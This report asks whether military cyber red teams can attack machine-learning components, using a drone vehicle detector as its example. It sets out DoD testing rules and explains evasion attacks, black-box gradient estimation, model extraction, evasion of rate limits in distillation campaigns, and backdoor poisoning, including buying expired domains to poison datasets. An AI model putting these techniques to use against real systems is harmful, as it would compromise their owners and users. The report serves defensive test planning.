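# Whether cyber penetration teams can act as adversarial machine learning red teams

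## What cyber red teams do, and why learned systems raise a new question

In red teaming, one group imitates an enemy to test another group's defenses. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, traces the color to Cold War military simulations in which red "enemy" teams faced blue "home" teams. Security professionals adopted the terms for attacks on buildings and computer networks, and AI developers later borrowed them. Armed forces now have cyber red teams that break into military networks and software, with permission, before a real adversary does.

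Some of the equipment those forces buy contains machine learning, which is software whose behavior comes from data instead of rules written by a programmer. Such software has all the ordinary weaknesses of a computer system and some of its own. For example, an attacker can make an object detector miss a truck by changing how the truck looks, without touching a computer network. The study of such attacks and the defenses against them is called adversarial machine learning. The field developed largely in universities and company laboratories, among people who had little involvement in breaking into networks. Whether existing cyber teams can do this work, or armed forces need other people for it, is an unsettled staffing question.

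Most of the public record concerns the US Department of Defense (DoD), which has also used the name Department of War (DoW) since September 2025.

### Penetration tests and red team engagements

A penetration test is an authorized attempt to find and exploit weaknesses in a network or program, usually with its owner's cooperation. The testers can read design documents and scan openly, because they want to find as many serious weaknesses as the time allows. A cyber red team is authorized to imitate a real adversary against networks and software, usually without warning the defenders. The owner then learns whether the defenders noticed, how quickly they reacted and whether the mission survived. A test cannot show these things if the defenders know about it in advance. However, a red team may need only one way in, and if it uses the first one it finds, it leaves the others untested.

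The distinction is less clear in official usage. Manual 5000.103 (DoW, 2026), which covers cyber testing during a system's development, defines penetration testing as an authorized, simulated attack that looks for security weaknesses, but does not specify whether the defenders know about it. The manual also provides for "purple team" testing, which mixes cooperative and adversarial tactics in one event. It calls for even adversarial tactics to be collaborative in developmental tests, because test periods are short.

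US acquisition uses both methods, one after the other. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees testing of new systems under realistic conditions. In a memorandum on cybersecurity testing, DOT&E (2014) called for a "cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment", in which a team openly examines the system by reviewing documents, inspecting equipment, interviewing personnel, running automated scans and testing passwords. In the adversarial assessment that follows, a red team attacks the system as an enemy would. DOT&E allowed the red team to use findings from the cooperative phase in place of its own reconnaissance when necessary.

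The Navy's operational testers still work in this order. OPTEVFOR's *Cyber Handbook* (2025) lists the cooperative assessment, then the adversarial one, then a board that scores the data before it goes to DOT&E. Developmental testing has changed more. The Defense Acquisition University (DAU) announced that new policy would retire the six phases of cybersecurity testing then in use, along with terms such as "cooperative vulnerability identification". Manual 5000.103, in force since February 25, 2026, replaces the phases with a repeating cycle of planning, preparing, executing, evaluating and reporting.

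### The stages of an engagement

Suppose that a red team is to attack a small reconnaissance drone, its ground control station and the network that connects them.

Before testing begins, the system's owner and the team agree on what the team may touch. Under Manual 5000.103, a readiness review examines that agreement, including its lists of approved and forbidden targets. The test plan also defines how freely the team may move and how far it may adapt during the test. For the drone, the owner might permit attacks on the ground station but forbid interference with an aircraft in flight. Nobody may remove a component from the plan because they expect it to fail.

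The team then does reconnaissance to learn which software the ground station runs, which radio links reach the drone, who maintains it and which companies supply the parts. Planners gather much of this beforehand by mapping the "attack surface", the connections, components, suppliers and human contacts through which an attack could arrive. They add current intelligence on the methods of likely enemies.

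The team gains access by exploiting a weakness it has found, such as an unpatched program, a guessable password or a technician who opens a malicious attachment. DoW directs developmental testers to try newly discovered vulnerabilities as well as known ones from the government's National Vulnerability Database.

The first machine the team breaks into is rarely the one it needs to reach, so the team moves through the network. It might collect stored passwords from a technician's laptop, use them to enter a file server, and then move to the computer that loads mission plans onto the drone. Manual 5000.103 includes a test type for this kind of attack, "cyberspace kill chain testing", in which testers follow a planned scenario through each step of an attack until they create a planned effect. A separate network assessment checks the firewalls and internal divisions meant to stop this movement.

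The exercise is meant to produce an effect. For example, the team might alter a mission file so that the drone searches the wrong valley. If a real effect would endanger people or equipment, planners move the test to a cyber range, an isolated environment built for such attacks, or use a "white card", an agreed statement that an event has happened. Developmental testing on a closed range does not require a certified and accredited cyber red team. People from outside those teams could therefore attack a system there without red team certification, although other qualification rules may still apply to them.

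Finally, the team reports the techniques it used, the evidence that each one worked, and what the defenders prevented, detected, contained and recovered from. The deficiencies go into a tracking database, developers fix them, and testers try the attack again. Fixing and retesting suits conventional software well because a fault often has a location that someone can repair.

### What changes when part of the system learns

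Suppose the drone also has a camera and a detector that finds vehicles in the pictures. The detector's training data are thousands of aerial photographs in which people have drawn a box around each vehicle and labeled it. The detector is a model, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters, written θ. For a photograph xᵢ, the model's answer is f(xᵢ; θ), and L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ) measures its error against the correct labels yᵢ. Developers train the model by searching for values of θ that make the average error small over all the examples.

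The parameters normally stay fixed in flight. The drone feeds each new camera frame x to the model, a step called inference. The output f(x; θ) is a set of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score, such as "truck, 0.91". If a score exceeds a threshold, say 0.5, the operator gets an alert.

This is supervised learning, which DoD's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes as using correct labels in the training data to learn how to label new data. DoD's testers regard older, rule-based AI as "just software" that needs no special methods, but they see learned models differently. A computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, which generally have no clear meaning in terms of inputs and outputs. Small changes in the input can change the model's answer, which also depends in complicated ways on the training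 data. A test team that has watched the detector succeed on one road therefore has weaker grounds than usual for predicting what it will do on the next.

An attacker can target each part of this arrangement. In evasion, the attacker changes x, for instance with a painted pattern that lowers the truck's score from 0.91 to 0.30, so that no alert appears. In poisoning, the attacker changes the training examples, perhaps by adding unlabeled pictures of trucks with an orange panel, so that the finished model ignores any truck carrying that panel. In model extraction, the attacker sends the model many images, records its answers and uses them to build a working copy. In a pipeline attack, the attacker tampers with the sensors, data stores, training code, model files or deployment software used to produce and run the model, for example by swapping the model file before a technician loads it.

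The attack vector is the route an attack takes, such as a network, a radio link or a physical object. The AI attack effect is the change the attack causes in the model's output. The red team described above might use its routine methods to reach the server that stores the training photographs but not know which ones to alter, while a machine learning researcher might know which ones to alter but be unable to reach the server. The painted truck requires no break-in. Repair also differs, because there may be no faulty line of code to correct, and if the developers retrain the detector, the testers face a new model.

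### What the test rules require

DoD has already made attacks on models part of its testing. Manual 5000.101, effective December 9, 2024, governs operational and live fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Operational tests examine a system under realistic conditions of use. Live fire tests examine how lethal the system is and whether it survives attack, including cyberattack.

DoD (2024) words its provisions on adversarial testing more firmly in some paragraphs than in others. The general overview states that testing "will involve" scientific methods for evaluating a model's performance, and gives robustness against adversarial inputs as one example, alongside accuracy, precision and recall. In discussing the model as a component, the manual states that testing "may include" evaluation in the presence of adversarial attacks. The wording is firmest for live fire testing, which "must"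 include counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion and extraction, and must consider the data, the model and the sensors as additional places to attack.

Even the firm rule is unclear about model theft. The manual's glossary defines "extraction" as retrieving information from data with the help of AI, not as stealing a model. "Interrogation", defined as querying a system to obtain information, comes closer, because copying a model begins with queries. A program office that reads the glossary literally could conclude that it has no clear duty to find out whether an enemy can copy its detector.

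DoD also requires an independent test dataset that the developers never see, which can include spurious or erroneous inputs. For the drone, this would expose a detector that had memorized its training photographs. But it is a poor substitute for an attack, because it only samples the conditions the drone may meet and doesn't search for one in which the drone fails, as an adversary would.

The manual requires program managers to ensure that testers can obtain the model's training data and technical specifications. It also requires test organizations to help write contracts that give access to the model's architecture and trained parameters. Testers may well know more about the detector than an enemy would.

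Manual 5000.101 gives little guidance on who should carry out the attacks. Operational test agencies and live fire organizations plan and execute the tests, and the working group that supports them must include experts in AI or autonomous capabilities, learning models and related data. But the experts in this planning group are not necessarily attackers, and the manual does not assign the poisoning and evasion attacks to a cyber red team or any other named unit. It refers to companion manuals for the general conduct of survivability testing.

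The procedures are also narrow in scope. They center on supervised learning, which DoD considers the most mature area for such tests, and exclude reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and reward) and generative AI. The drone's detector is clearly within that scope. DoD undertook to update the manual as test procedures for the excluded types mature, so anyone who applies it should check for changes made since the 2024 text.

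Manual 5000.103 includes a table of attack surfaces, and its entry for AI tells planners to consider poisoning of training data and model parameters, "altered analytics and other attacks", and model extraction. The entry does not name evasion, although "altered analytics" could be read to include it. The manual also describes 26 types of cyber test, none of them specific to learned models. Several would still apply to the drone's pipeline, including supply chain testing and penetration testing of the "software factory" where developers build and release code.

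DoW assigns these tests to a "responsible cyber DT&E team" (developmental test and evaluation). The qualification rules the manual cites are for the cyber workforce and cyber red teams. AI experts join the cyber working group "as appropriate", in a list that also covers cloud technologies and control systems. These provisions put attacks on models within the cyber testers' scope without requiring any of them to know how to perform one.

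Guidance also supports adversarial testing, but less strongly. DoD's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) includes it among its methods for planning and executing tests.

### Why "AI red-teaming" often means prompting a chatbot

Outside defense testing, the phrase "AI red-teaming" instead brings to mind attempts to make chatbots misbehave. In August 2023 the White House co-hosted a competition at the hacker conference DEF CON, where thousands of people signed up to test eight large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots. As CSET recounts, participants typed messages to try to get the models to misbehave, for instance by confidently stating a wrong answer to a math problem or revealing a fake credit card number. Publicity about expert "red teams" for systems such as OpenAI's GPT-4 strengthened the association.

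Researchers, officials and company representatives at a December 2024 CSET workshop knew of no agreed best practices for AI red-teaming (CSET, 2025). Many people take the term to mean trying to get unwanted outputs from a generative model. Discussions of red-teaming often leave out specialized models, perhaps because debates on AI safety focus on general-purpose systems.

That sense is too narrow for the drone. Its detector takes images as input, not instructions in English, so it cannot be prompted. Prompting also leaves out poisoned training data and stolen model files, and it tends to test a model by itself, whereas the drone's detector receives images from a camera and passes its results to an operator. Manual 5000.101 excludes generative AI, so a team that could only prompt chatbots would have nothing to test under it. Some companies use the term more broadly. CSET notes that Google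 counts model theft and hidden triggers among its red team attacks, and that NVIDIA examines the whole development pipeline.

For the purposes of military testing, an AI red team is a team that imitates an adversary attacking the learned parts of a system, whoever staffs it. Like any red team, it can prove that a weakness exists, but its failure to find one proves very little, so its members' competence is especially important.

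### Four ways to staff the work

One proposal is to train the existing cyber red teams, which already break into military networks, to attack models as well. Another is to create specialist cells, standing units separate from the cyber red teams, that mainly attack learned systems. A third is for test organizations to borrow researchers from universities, national laboratories and government-sponsored research centers for particular tests. The last is to put network attackers and machine learning specialists in one team that plans and carries out the whole attack.

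## Skills needed to fool or copy a finished model

Evasion and model extraction do not change the model itself. The attacker chooses inputs and, usually, studies the outputs. Penetration testers do much the same when they probe a program without its source code, so their skills carry over to some steps of these attacks. Other steps require mathematics that testers have had little reason to learn.

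Published standards give a rough idea of what testers normally know. CREST (2022), a body that certifies security testers, examines candidates for its infrastructure certificate on operating systems, common network services and network infrastructure, partly through a hands-on "assault course". The Department of Defense's *541 Vulnerability Assessment Analyst Career Pathway* describes a role that includes conducting authorized penetration tests of enterprise networks and assessing network boundaries and applications. The department also expects people in this role to know of specialized tools for less common systems, such as industrial control systems, so there is some precedent for extending the role to other kinds of systems. An individual tester may know much more than these documents require, but a test organization cannot count on it.

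*Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, an article from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, describes a method for testing systems that contain a learned model. The method borrows from red teaming but treats cyber vulnerabilities and adversarial machine learning vulnerabilities as separate parts of the evaluation.

### The search for a small change

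Suppose an attacker has a photograph x of a truck, with the correct label y, and wants the drone's detector to get it wrong. The attacker looks for a change d, with one number for each pixel, that makes the model's error as large as possible while no pixel changes by more than a small amount e:

maximize L(f(x + d; θ), y), subject to |dᵢ| ≤ e for every pixel i.

L is the error measure that the developers reduced during training by adjusting θ. The attacker instead adjusts the photograph to make L large, leaving θ unchanged. The limit e keeps the change too small to matter to a human viewer. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) justified setting the limit pixel by pixel on the grounds that digital images often store only 8 bits per pixel. This discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not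 respond to differences of that size.

Writing the attack as an optimization problem takes university calculus and some familiarity with how developers train models. A penetration tester would more naturally try inputs to find one that breaks the program.

A simple model shows why that habit fails. Suppose the detector computed its truck score as a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀₀, where each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Let e be 0.01, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Changing pixel i by dᵢ changes the score by wᵢdᵢ. To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker adds 0.01 to each pixel with a positive weight and subtracts 0.01 from each pixel with a negative one. Each change raises the score by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so together they raise it by 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1.0. Reversing the sign of every change lowers the score by 1.0 instead.

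If the attacker instead picks each sign independently at random, the contributions are as large as before but mostly cancel. The sum of 10,000 such terms of size 0.0001 has an average of zero and a standard deviation of √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01. A typical random pattern therefore moves the score by about 0.01, a hundredth as much as the aligned pattern does. Trying many patterns hardly helps, because the best of a million would move the score by only about 0.05.

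Suppose the score is the log-odds of the model's confidence p, ln(p/(1 − p)). A confidence of 0.91 corresponds to log-odds of 2.31. If the attacker may change each pixel by 8 of the 255 brightness steps, the aligned pattern lowers the log-odds by about 3.14, and the confidence falls to 0.30, below the operator's alert threshold of 0.5. Random noise of the same strength leaves the confidence at about 0.91.

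Random probing works much better on ordinary software than on the linear model. Testers often "fuzz" a program by feeding it large numbers of malformed inputs until one makes it crash. A single coding mistake may cause a crash on a huge range of inputs, such as every file name longer than 255 characters, and a crash is easy to notice. The linear model doesn't crash, and the harmful patterns are a tiny fraction of the possible ones. A tester who tried only random noise on the detector could easily mistake the lack of failures for robustness.

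Goodfellow and colleagues found that training a neural network on images with random noise barely protected it against images altered to fool it. They tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A network with ordinary training misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. In one version of the noise training, which randomly added or subtracted a fixed amount at each pixel, the error rate was still 86.2%. Training on deliberately altered images instead reduced it to 17.9%.

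### From the linear model to a real network

A neural network is not a weighted sum, but near any one photograph it often behaves roughly like one. The gradient of L with respect to the photograph, written ∇ₓL, lists how steeply the error rises as each pixel changes, and it takes over the part that the weights played above. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the "fast gradient sign method", which sets

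d = e × sign(∇ₓL).

The attacker changes each pixel by the full allowance e, in whichever direction increases the error. The attacker finds these directions by computing the gradient with backpropagation, which developers also use in training, so one attack takes little more work than one training step. Stronger methods take many smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

Even simple models were badly affected. A logistic model, which converts a weighted sum into a probability, told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. With e at 0.25, the error rate rose to 99%. A change of this size is large for a photograph, but MNIST digits are almost pure black and white, and people can still read them after the change. The same researchers also changed the label that a large image classifier, GoogLeNet, gave to a photograph, using a much smaller change equivalent to one step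 of an 8-bit image.

Running this attack takes far less skill than inventing it. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes a software library that offers the attack as a single function call, with e as a setting. Penetration testers constantly use exploits that other people have written, and this is a similar task. They would need to load the model and prepare its inputs, which is ordinary programming.

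The work gets harder when the packaged attack does not fit the target. The drone's detector returns a set of boxes instead of a single label, so someone must decide what L should measure. If L counts only the score of the strongest box on the truck, the attack may suppress that box and leave a neighboring one that still triggers the alert. The system may also round its inputs or contain another step that makes the gradient useless, in which case the software runs without an error message but produces a weak attack. Recognizing and fixing these problems takes experience with model training, which penetration testers normally lack.

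Researchers still dispute why small changes to an input have such large effects. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as generally accepted, but *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) presented it alongside competing explanations. One is that the harmful inputs lie in rare pockets that ordinary data almost never reach. Another is that models rely on features that predict the label well but are easy to disturb. An attacker does not need to know which explanation is right, because following the gradient works regardless.

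### Attacks on a hidden model

Everything so far assumes white-box access, because computing the gradient directly requires the model's parameters. DoD testers may well have them under the department's access rules, but an enemy usually would not. A National Academies committee advising the Air Force judged in *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) that attacks needing unimpeded access to a model are unlikely to be practical against fielded systems with normal protections.

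Attackers without access to the target's gradient can estimate it from the target's answers, or they can train a substitute model and attack that. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025), a review of model theft, distinguishes these two approaches.

Estimating the gradient is straightforward in the linear example. The attacker submits the original photograph, notes the score, then raises one pixel by 0.01 and submits it again. The score goes up by 0.0001 if that pixel's weight is positive and down by 0.0001 if it is negative. After repeating this for every pixel, which takes 10,001 queries in total, the attacker knows the sign of every weight and can build the same aligned pattern as somebody who had read the weights from the file.

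A real network's slopes vary from point to point, so the attacker must repeat the estimate as the photograph changes. Ten steps at this rate would take about 100,000 queries. Methods that need fewer queries shift many pixels at once in random directions, measure the effect of each shift and average the results. These random shifts help because every query contributes to an estimate of the gradient, whereas each attempt with blind noise is a separate guess.

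The form of the model's answer matters as much as the number of queries. Many interfaces round the confidence to two decimal places. At a confidence of 0.91, the 0.0001 change in log-odds from a single pixel moves the confidence by less than 0.00001, so rounding hides it. If the operator's screen shows only whether there is an alert, the attacker must work close to the threshold, where a slight change in the input makes the alert appear or disappear.

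Penetration testers have relevant experience here. When they can see only whether a web page has loaded, they can extract the contents of the database behind it, one yes-or-no answer at a time. They know how to automate thousands of requests, notice when an interface behaves inconsistently, and keep going for days with little feedback. They would still need someone to choose the estimation method and to judge whether a run failed because the model is strong or because the estimate was bad.

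A transfer attack needs far fewer queries to the target. The attacker submits images similar to those the target handles, then trains a substitute model on the images and the labels the target returns. The attacker knows the substitute's parameters, so they can compute its gradients as in a white-box attack, use them to alter images, and try those images on the target. Oliynyk and colleagues credit Nicolas Papernot's group with first demonstrating this attack. An attacker may even skip the queries and train the substitute on public data, since an image that fools one model often fools others with a different design or different training data.

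How often an attack built on one model fools another varies widely. In the MNIST experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, images built to fool an ordinary network caused an 89.4% error rate in that network, but 19.6% in a network hardened by training on such images. Images built against the hardened network caused a 40.9% error rate in the ordinary one. Even so, the National Academies committee thought white-box attacks may still matter in the field because an enemy can develop them on a more accessible model and transfer them to the target.

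Training a good substitute is everyday work for a machine learning engineer. It involves choosing an architecture, collecting suitable images, noticing when training has gone wrong and making attacks more likely to transfer, perhaps by attacking several substitutes at once. Nothing in the standards for penetration testers suggests that they have these skills.

### Patterns on real objects

An enemy who wants to hide a truck from a drone can usually alter the truck but not the drone's image file. The National Academies committee listed camouflage, concealment and deception among the attacks that remain possible even when cyber defenses work, and described an experiment in which a system mistook altered stop signs for speed limit signs. MITRE, which runs research centers for the US government, also gives the example of a sticker on a stop sign, and notes that attackers can design and test such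 an attack independently and release it when they are ready. If they work on their own models, the target's owner has no queries to detect.

The physical world makes the optimization harder. In the digital attack, d can take a different value for every pixel of one particular photograph. A painted pattern p has to work in photographs that nobody has taken yet. The attacker therefore maximizes an average,

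average over t of L(f(A(x, p, t); θ), y),

where t is a combination of viewing angle, distance and light, and A(x, p, t) is the picture that results when the pattern is on the truck under those conditions. In practice the attacker draws many random combinations, simulates the picture for each, averages the gradients and adjusts the pattern. A pattern that works brilliantly from directly overhead but fails from the side loses to one that works moderately well from both.

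The camera's distance alone rules out many designs. If each pixel covers 2 cm of ground from a height of 100 m, it covers 10 cm from 500 m. A painted stripe 5 cm wide spans two and a half pixels from 100 m but half a pixel from 500 m, where it blurs into its surroundings. A pattern meant to work at both heights needs broad shapes, so the attacker has fewer independent choices than the 10,000 pixels of the linear example.

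Color is also a constraint, because printers and paints cannot reproduce every color a screen can, and the same ink looks different on canvas and on steel, or at noon and at dusk. A careful attacker prints a chart of known colors, photographs it with a camera like the drone's, and restricts the search to colors that print and photograph reliably.

The attacker also has to understand the drone's sensor. A thermal camera records heat, so a visible pattern may have no effect on it unless the paints also differ in how they emit heat. Automatic exposure, lens blur and video compression all change the pattern before it reaches the model. If the drone's software combines several frames before it raises an alert, the pattern must keep working for a stretch of flight.

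This work requires skills in optimization, computer graphics, optics and field trials. A penetration tester normally has none of these, and many machine learning researchers would also need help because they have worked only with digital images. The tester's reconnaissance is valuable earlier, for finding out which camera and detection software the drone carries.

It is unclear how well these attacks work outside controlled trials. *SABER*, DARPA's description of a program to build an AI red team, states that researchers have typically tested physical patches and model theft under "relatively pristine control" compared with a battlefield, and that nobody has demonstrated such attacks in operational settings. A team that can make a patch work in a laboratory has therefore shown only part of the skill that a military test requires.

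### Copying a simple model exactly

Extraction starts from the same kind of query, but the attacker now wants the model itself. For the simplest models, school algebra is enough. A logistic model with n inputs computes the log-odds of its confidence as

ln(p/(1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b,

where b is a constant called the bias. If the interface reports p, the attacker can calculate the left side, and the attacker chose the x values. Each query therefore gives one linear equation. There are n weights and one bias to find, so n + 1 well-chosen queries recover the model completely.

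With two inputs, three queries are enough:

| Query (x₁, x₂) | Reported confidence | Log-odds | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.269 | −1 | b = −1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | w₁ + b = 1, so w₁ = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.622 | 0.5 | w₂ + b = 0.5, so w₂ = 1.5 |

The attacker can now predict the answer to any other query. At (1, 1) the log-odds should be 2 + 1.5 − 1 = 2.5, a confidence of 0.924, and the attacker can confirm this with one more query. The attacker must choose queries that give independent equations. With (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), which lie on one line, the attacker would have learned the sum w₁ + w₂ but not the separate weights. Rounding does less harm here than in the gradient attack. From confidences rounded to 0.27, 0.73 and 0.62, the attacker would calculate weights of about 1.99 and 1.48.

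In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues trained logistic models on several public datasets and recovered each with n + 1 queries, where n is the number of input features. This took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. The researchers also attacked models they had trained in their own accounts on commercial services. Copying a digit classifier on Amazon's service took 650 queries and 70 seconds.

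A penetration tester could learn this attack from a textbook in an afternoon and automate it with a short script. An attacker may first have to work out what type of model is running or how the service converts raw data into the inputs x. Tramèr and colleagues found some of these details by probing the interface, and testers do similar work when they meet an undocumented network protocol.

### Why attackers usually settle for an approximate copy of a deep network

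When a network has a hidden layer, its parameters interact nonlinearly, so an attacker can't solve for them directly. The attacker has to search for values that fit the target's recorded answers, and the search can stop at values that fit those answers well but don't match the target everywhere. Tramèr and colleagues tried this on a network with one hidden layer of 20 units and 2,225 unknown parameters. Their copy agreed with the target on 98.17% of test inputs after 1,112 queries and on 99.96% after 11,125. Their attacks on multiclass logistic models and neural networks needed up to 100 times as many queries when the interface returned only labels, without confidence values.

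Cryptographers have come to specialize in making exact copies of deeper networks, and they see recovering a network's parameters as similar to recovering a cipher's secret key. Many networks consist of units that output zero until their input passes a certain level. Between these switching points the whole network behaves linearly, so the attacker looks for inputs at which a unit switches on or off and uses them to reconstruct the layers one by one. Mistakes in an early layer carry into later ones, and some units switch on so rarely that the attacker struggles to find them. According to *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026), the first work in this line of research assumed that the attacker already knew the number of layers and the size of each.

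As of September 2026, the state of the art in copying a model almost exactly from its labels alone is far from working on a drone's detector. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) did this for trained networks, which they believe nobody had done before for networks of this kind. Their targets had four or six hidden layers of only 16 units each and roughly 14,000 parameters, whereas a vision model may have hundreds of millions. The smaller networks took about 5 billion queries each and the larger ones about 106 billion. At 30 images per second, a common video rate, that many queries would take more than five years for a smaller network and more than a century for a larger one.

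The copies gave the same label as the originals on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 test inputs. Ito and colleagues used random numbers as test inputs, not pictures, so these figures do not directly show how well the copies would agree with the originals on real images. They also assumed that the attacker knows the architecture and can submit any numbers as input, and that the model calculates with high precision. They developed the ideas and experiments themselves, but used OpenAI's Codex, an AI programming assistant, to help write and debug their code. *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) has a mathematician at the US Naval Postgraduate School among its co-authors. Its extraction experiments also gave the attacker extra help, in this case privileged access to the target's gradients, internal activations and parameters.

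Few penetration testers, and probably few machine learning engineers, could carry out such an attack, but an exact copy is seldom necessary. Attackers usually train a substitute, as they do in a transfer attack. Oliynyk and colleagues found 97 papers that introduced ways of stealing a model's behavior, 47 of them on image classifiers. To steal an image classifier, attackers can use pictures from the same source as the original training data, pictures of similar things or even unrelated pictures. Some methods need no pictures. *FlowGuard* (2026), a paper on the theft of intrusion detectors in energy systems, describes these methods as training a second model alongside the substitute to turn random noise into queries.

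Deciding whether the copy is good enough takes some statistical care. Suppose the drone's detector correctly judges 90 of 100 pictures as "truck" or "no truck". A copy that also gets 90 right, but makes its mistakes on ten different pictures, has the same accuracy yet agrees with the original on only 80. Oliynyk and colleagues call this agreement fidelity, and use transferability for the share of images built to fool the copy that also fool the original. A commercial thief mainly needs accuracy, while an enemy who wants to hide trucks needs transferability and can tolerate an otherwise mediocre copy. A test report that gives only one of these figures can mislead the people deciding whether to fix the system.

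Published experiments offer limited guidance for military targets. Oliynyk and colleagues found that only a small fraction of past attacks can be compared with one another, because researchers gave their attackers such different knowledge and numbers of queries. Studies outside image classification, including those on object detectors, were too scattered to support general conclusions. A team attacking the drone would therefore have to adapt methods and judge the results itself, and people who have trained and compared many models would be better prepared to do that.

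### Getting enough answers

An attacker still has to obtain the model's answers, and owners try to prevent this. The National Academies committee included authentication and rate limiting (a cap on requests in a given period) among the first lines of defense for AI systems. *FlowGuard* describes two detectors that look for suspicious patterns in queries, one of which checks whether the distances between a client's queries are distributed unnaturally. Both need enough queries from each identity to raise an alarm, so an attacker who divides the work among many identities may escape notice.

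Penetration testers are good at getting around usage limits. They routinely test whether a limit applies to an account, a network address or a whole organization, whether an older version of the interface lacks it, and how slowly they must work to avoid setting off an alarm.

Recent accusations against Chinese AI companies suggest that such skills are valuable at a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) claimed that three companies had made over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account, to train their own models on the answers. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026) alleged that several companies had spread their requests over different providers,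 used networks of proxies to get around regional restrictions and switched routes automatically when one was blocked. These claims come from an affected company and US agencies, and they concern language models. If they are accurate, the campaigns depended on getting around access controls as well as on engineers who could turn the answers into a working model.

A drone's detector has no public accounts, so an enemy would have to capture a drone and query its detector on a workbench, where a network rate limit would not apply, or find a route into the ground station. A cyber red team is well equipped to look for such a route. If that route leads to the model file, the attacker can copy the parameters directly instead of reconstructing them from queries.

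## Skills needed to corrupt training data or the pipeline

An intruder who can copy a model file can often change it too, along with the pictures and code that produced it. To poison the detector, the attacker must get altered pictures into the training set, usually by breaking into a system, compromising a supplier or influencing what the developers collect. Cyber red teams know a good deal about these methods. But choosing the pictures is a machine learning problem, because they must change the model as intended, survive the developers' data cleaning and leave ordinary test scores intact.

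### Lower accuracy or a hidden trigger

Some poisoning just makes a model perform worse. If an attacker deletes the boxes around many trucks in the training photographs, the detector learns to treat trucks as background and misses more of them. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that neural networks tolerate a lot of random labeling error. This makes random damage less effective than one might expect. Damage severe enough to matter tends to show up in the developers' own tests.

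A backdoor is harder to notice because the model behaves normally until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in its input. Suppose the drone's detector finds 900 of 1,000 trucks in an ordinary test. A backdoored version may also find 900, because none of those trucks carries the attacker's trigger, an orange panel. It may then miss 95 of 100 trucks that carry the panel. Testers also need to know how an unpoisoned detector handles the same 100 trucks. If it misses 20 of them because the panel hides part of the vehicle, the backdoor accounts for only 75 of the 95 misses.

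The developers do the attacker's work for them. They train on a mixture of clean pictures x with correct labels y, and poisoned pictures T(x), to which the attacker has added the trigger and given false labels y′. Training therefore searches for the parameters θ that

minimize Σ L(f(x; θ), y) over the clean pictures + Σ L(f(T(x); θ), y′) over the poisoned ones.

A flexible model can make both sums small as long as it can tell T(x) from x, so it can learn the backdoor without losing accuracy on clean pictures. But if the attacker chooses a bad trigger, such as a white panel when many ordinary trucks have white canvas covers, reducing one sum tends to increase the other. The backdoor may then fail, or the detector may miss ordinary trucks and reveal the attack.

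The attacker also has to decide how many pictures to alter and how conspicuous to make the trigger. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyses this trade-off for a very simple model, a linear classifier. Let π be the poisoned share of one class and α the strength of the trigger. Poisoning shifts the classifier's weights in the trigger's direction by an amount proportional to πα. Adding the trigger to an input moves it a distance α in the same direction, so the input's score shifts toward the attacker's label by an amount proportional to πα². An attacker who poisons a hundredth as many examples therefore needs a trigger ten times as strong to get the same effect.

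A model that learns its own features can learn to detect the trigger. In the analysis, the trigger's effect then grows as πα⁴, where π is the share of poisoned examples and α is the trigger's strength, so an attacker who poisons a hundredth as many examples needs a trigger only about 3.2 times as strong. The effect on clean accuracy grows only with π², which is tiny when π is small. In experiments on small image classifiers, networks that learn features also needed weaker triggers. The theory describes a single artificial neuron, so a red team cannot use it to decide how large to make the panel, but it shows that intuition from linear models would lead a tester to underestimate the danger.

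### Getting altered pictures into the training set

For years, researchers on poisoning mostly assumed that the attacker could already change the data. Carlini and colleagues studied how an attacker could gain that ability. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures from those addresses. Some of the addresses are on expired domains, and anyone who buys one of these domains can serve a different picture to everyone who later downloads the dataset.

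Carlini and colleagues studied ten datasets and found that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. To check that people still downloaded these datasets, they bought six expired domains for each one and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, although their server returned only an error message. They checked two datasets for signs that someone had already attacked them this way and found none.

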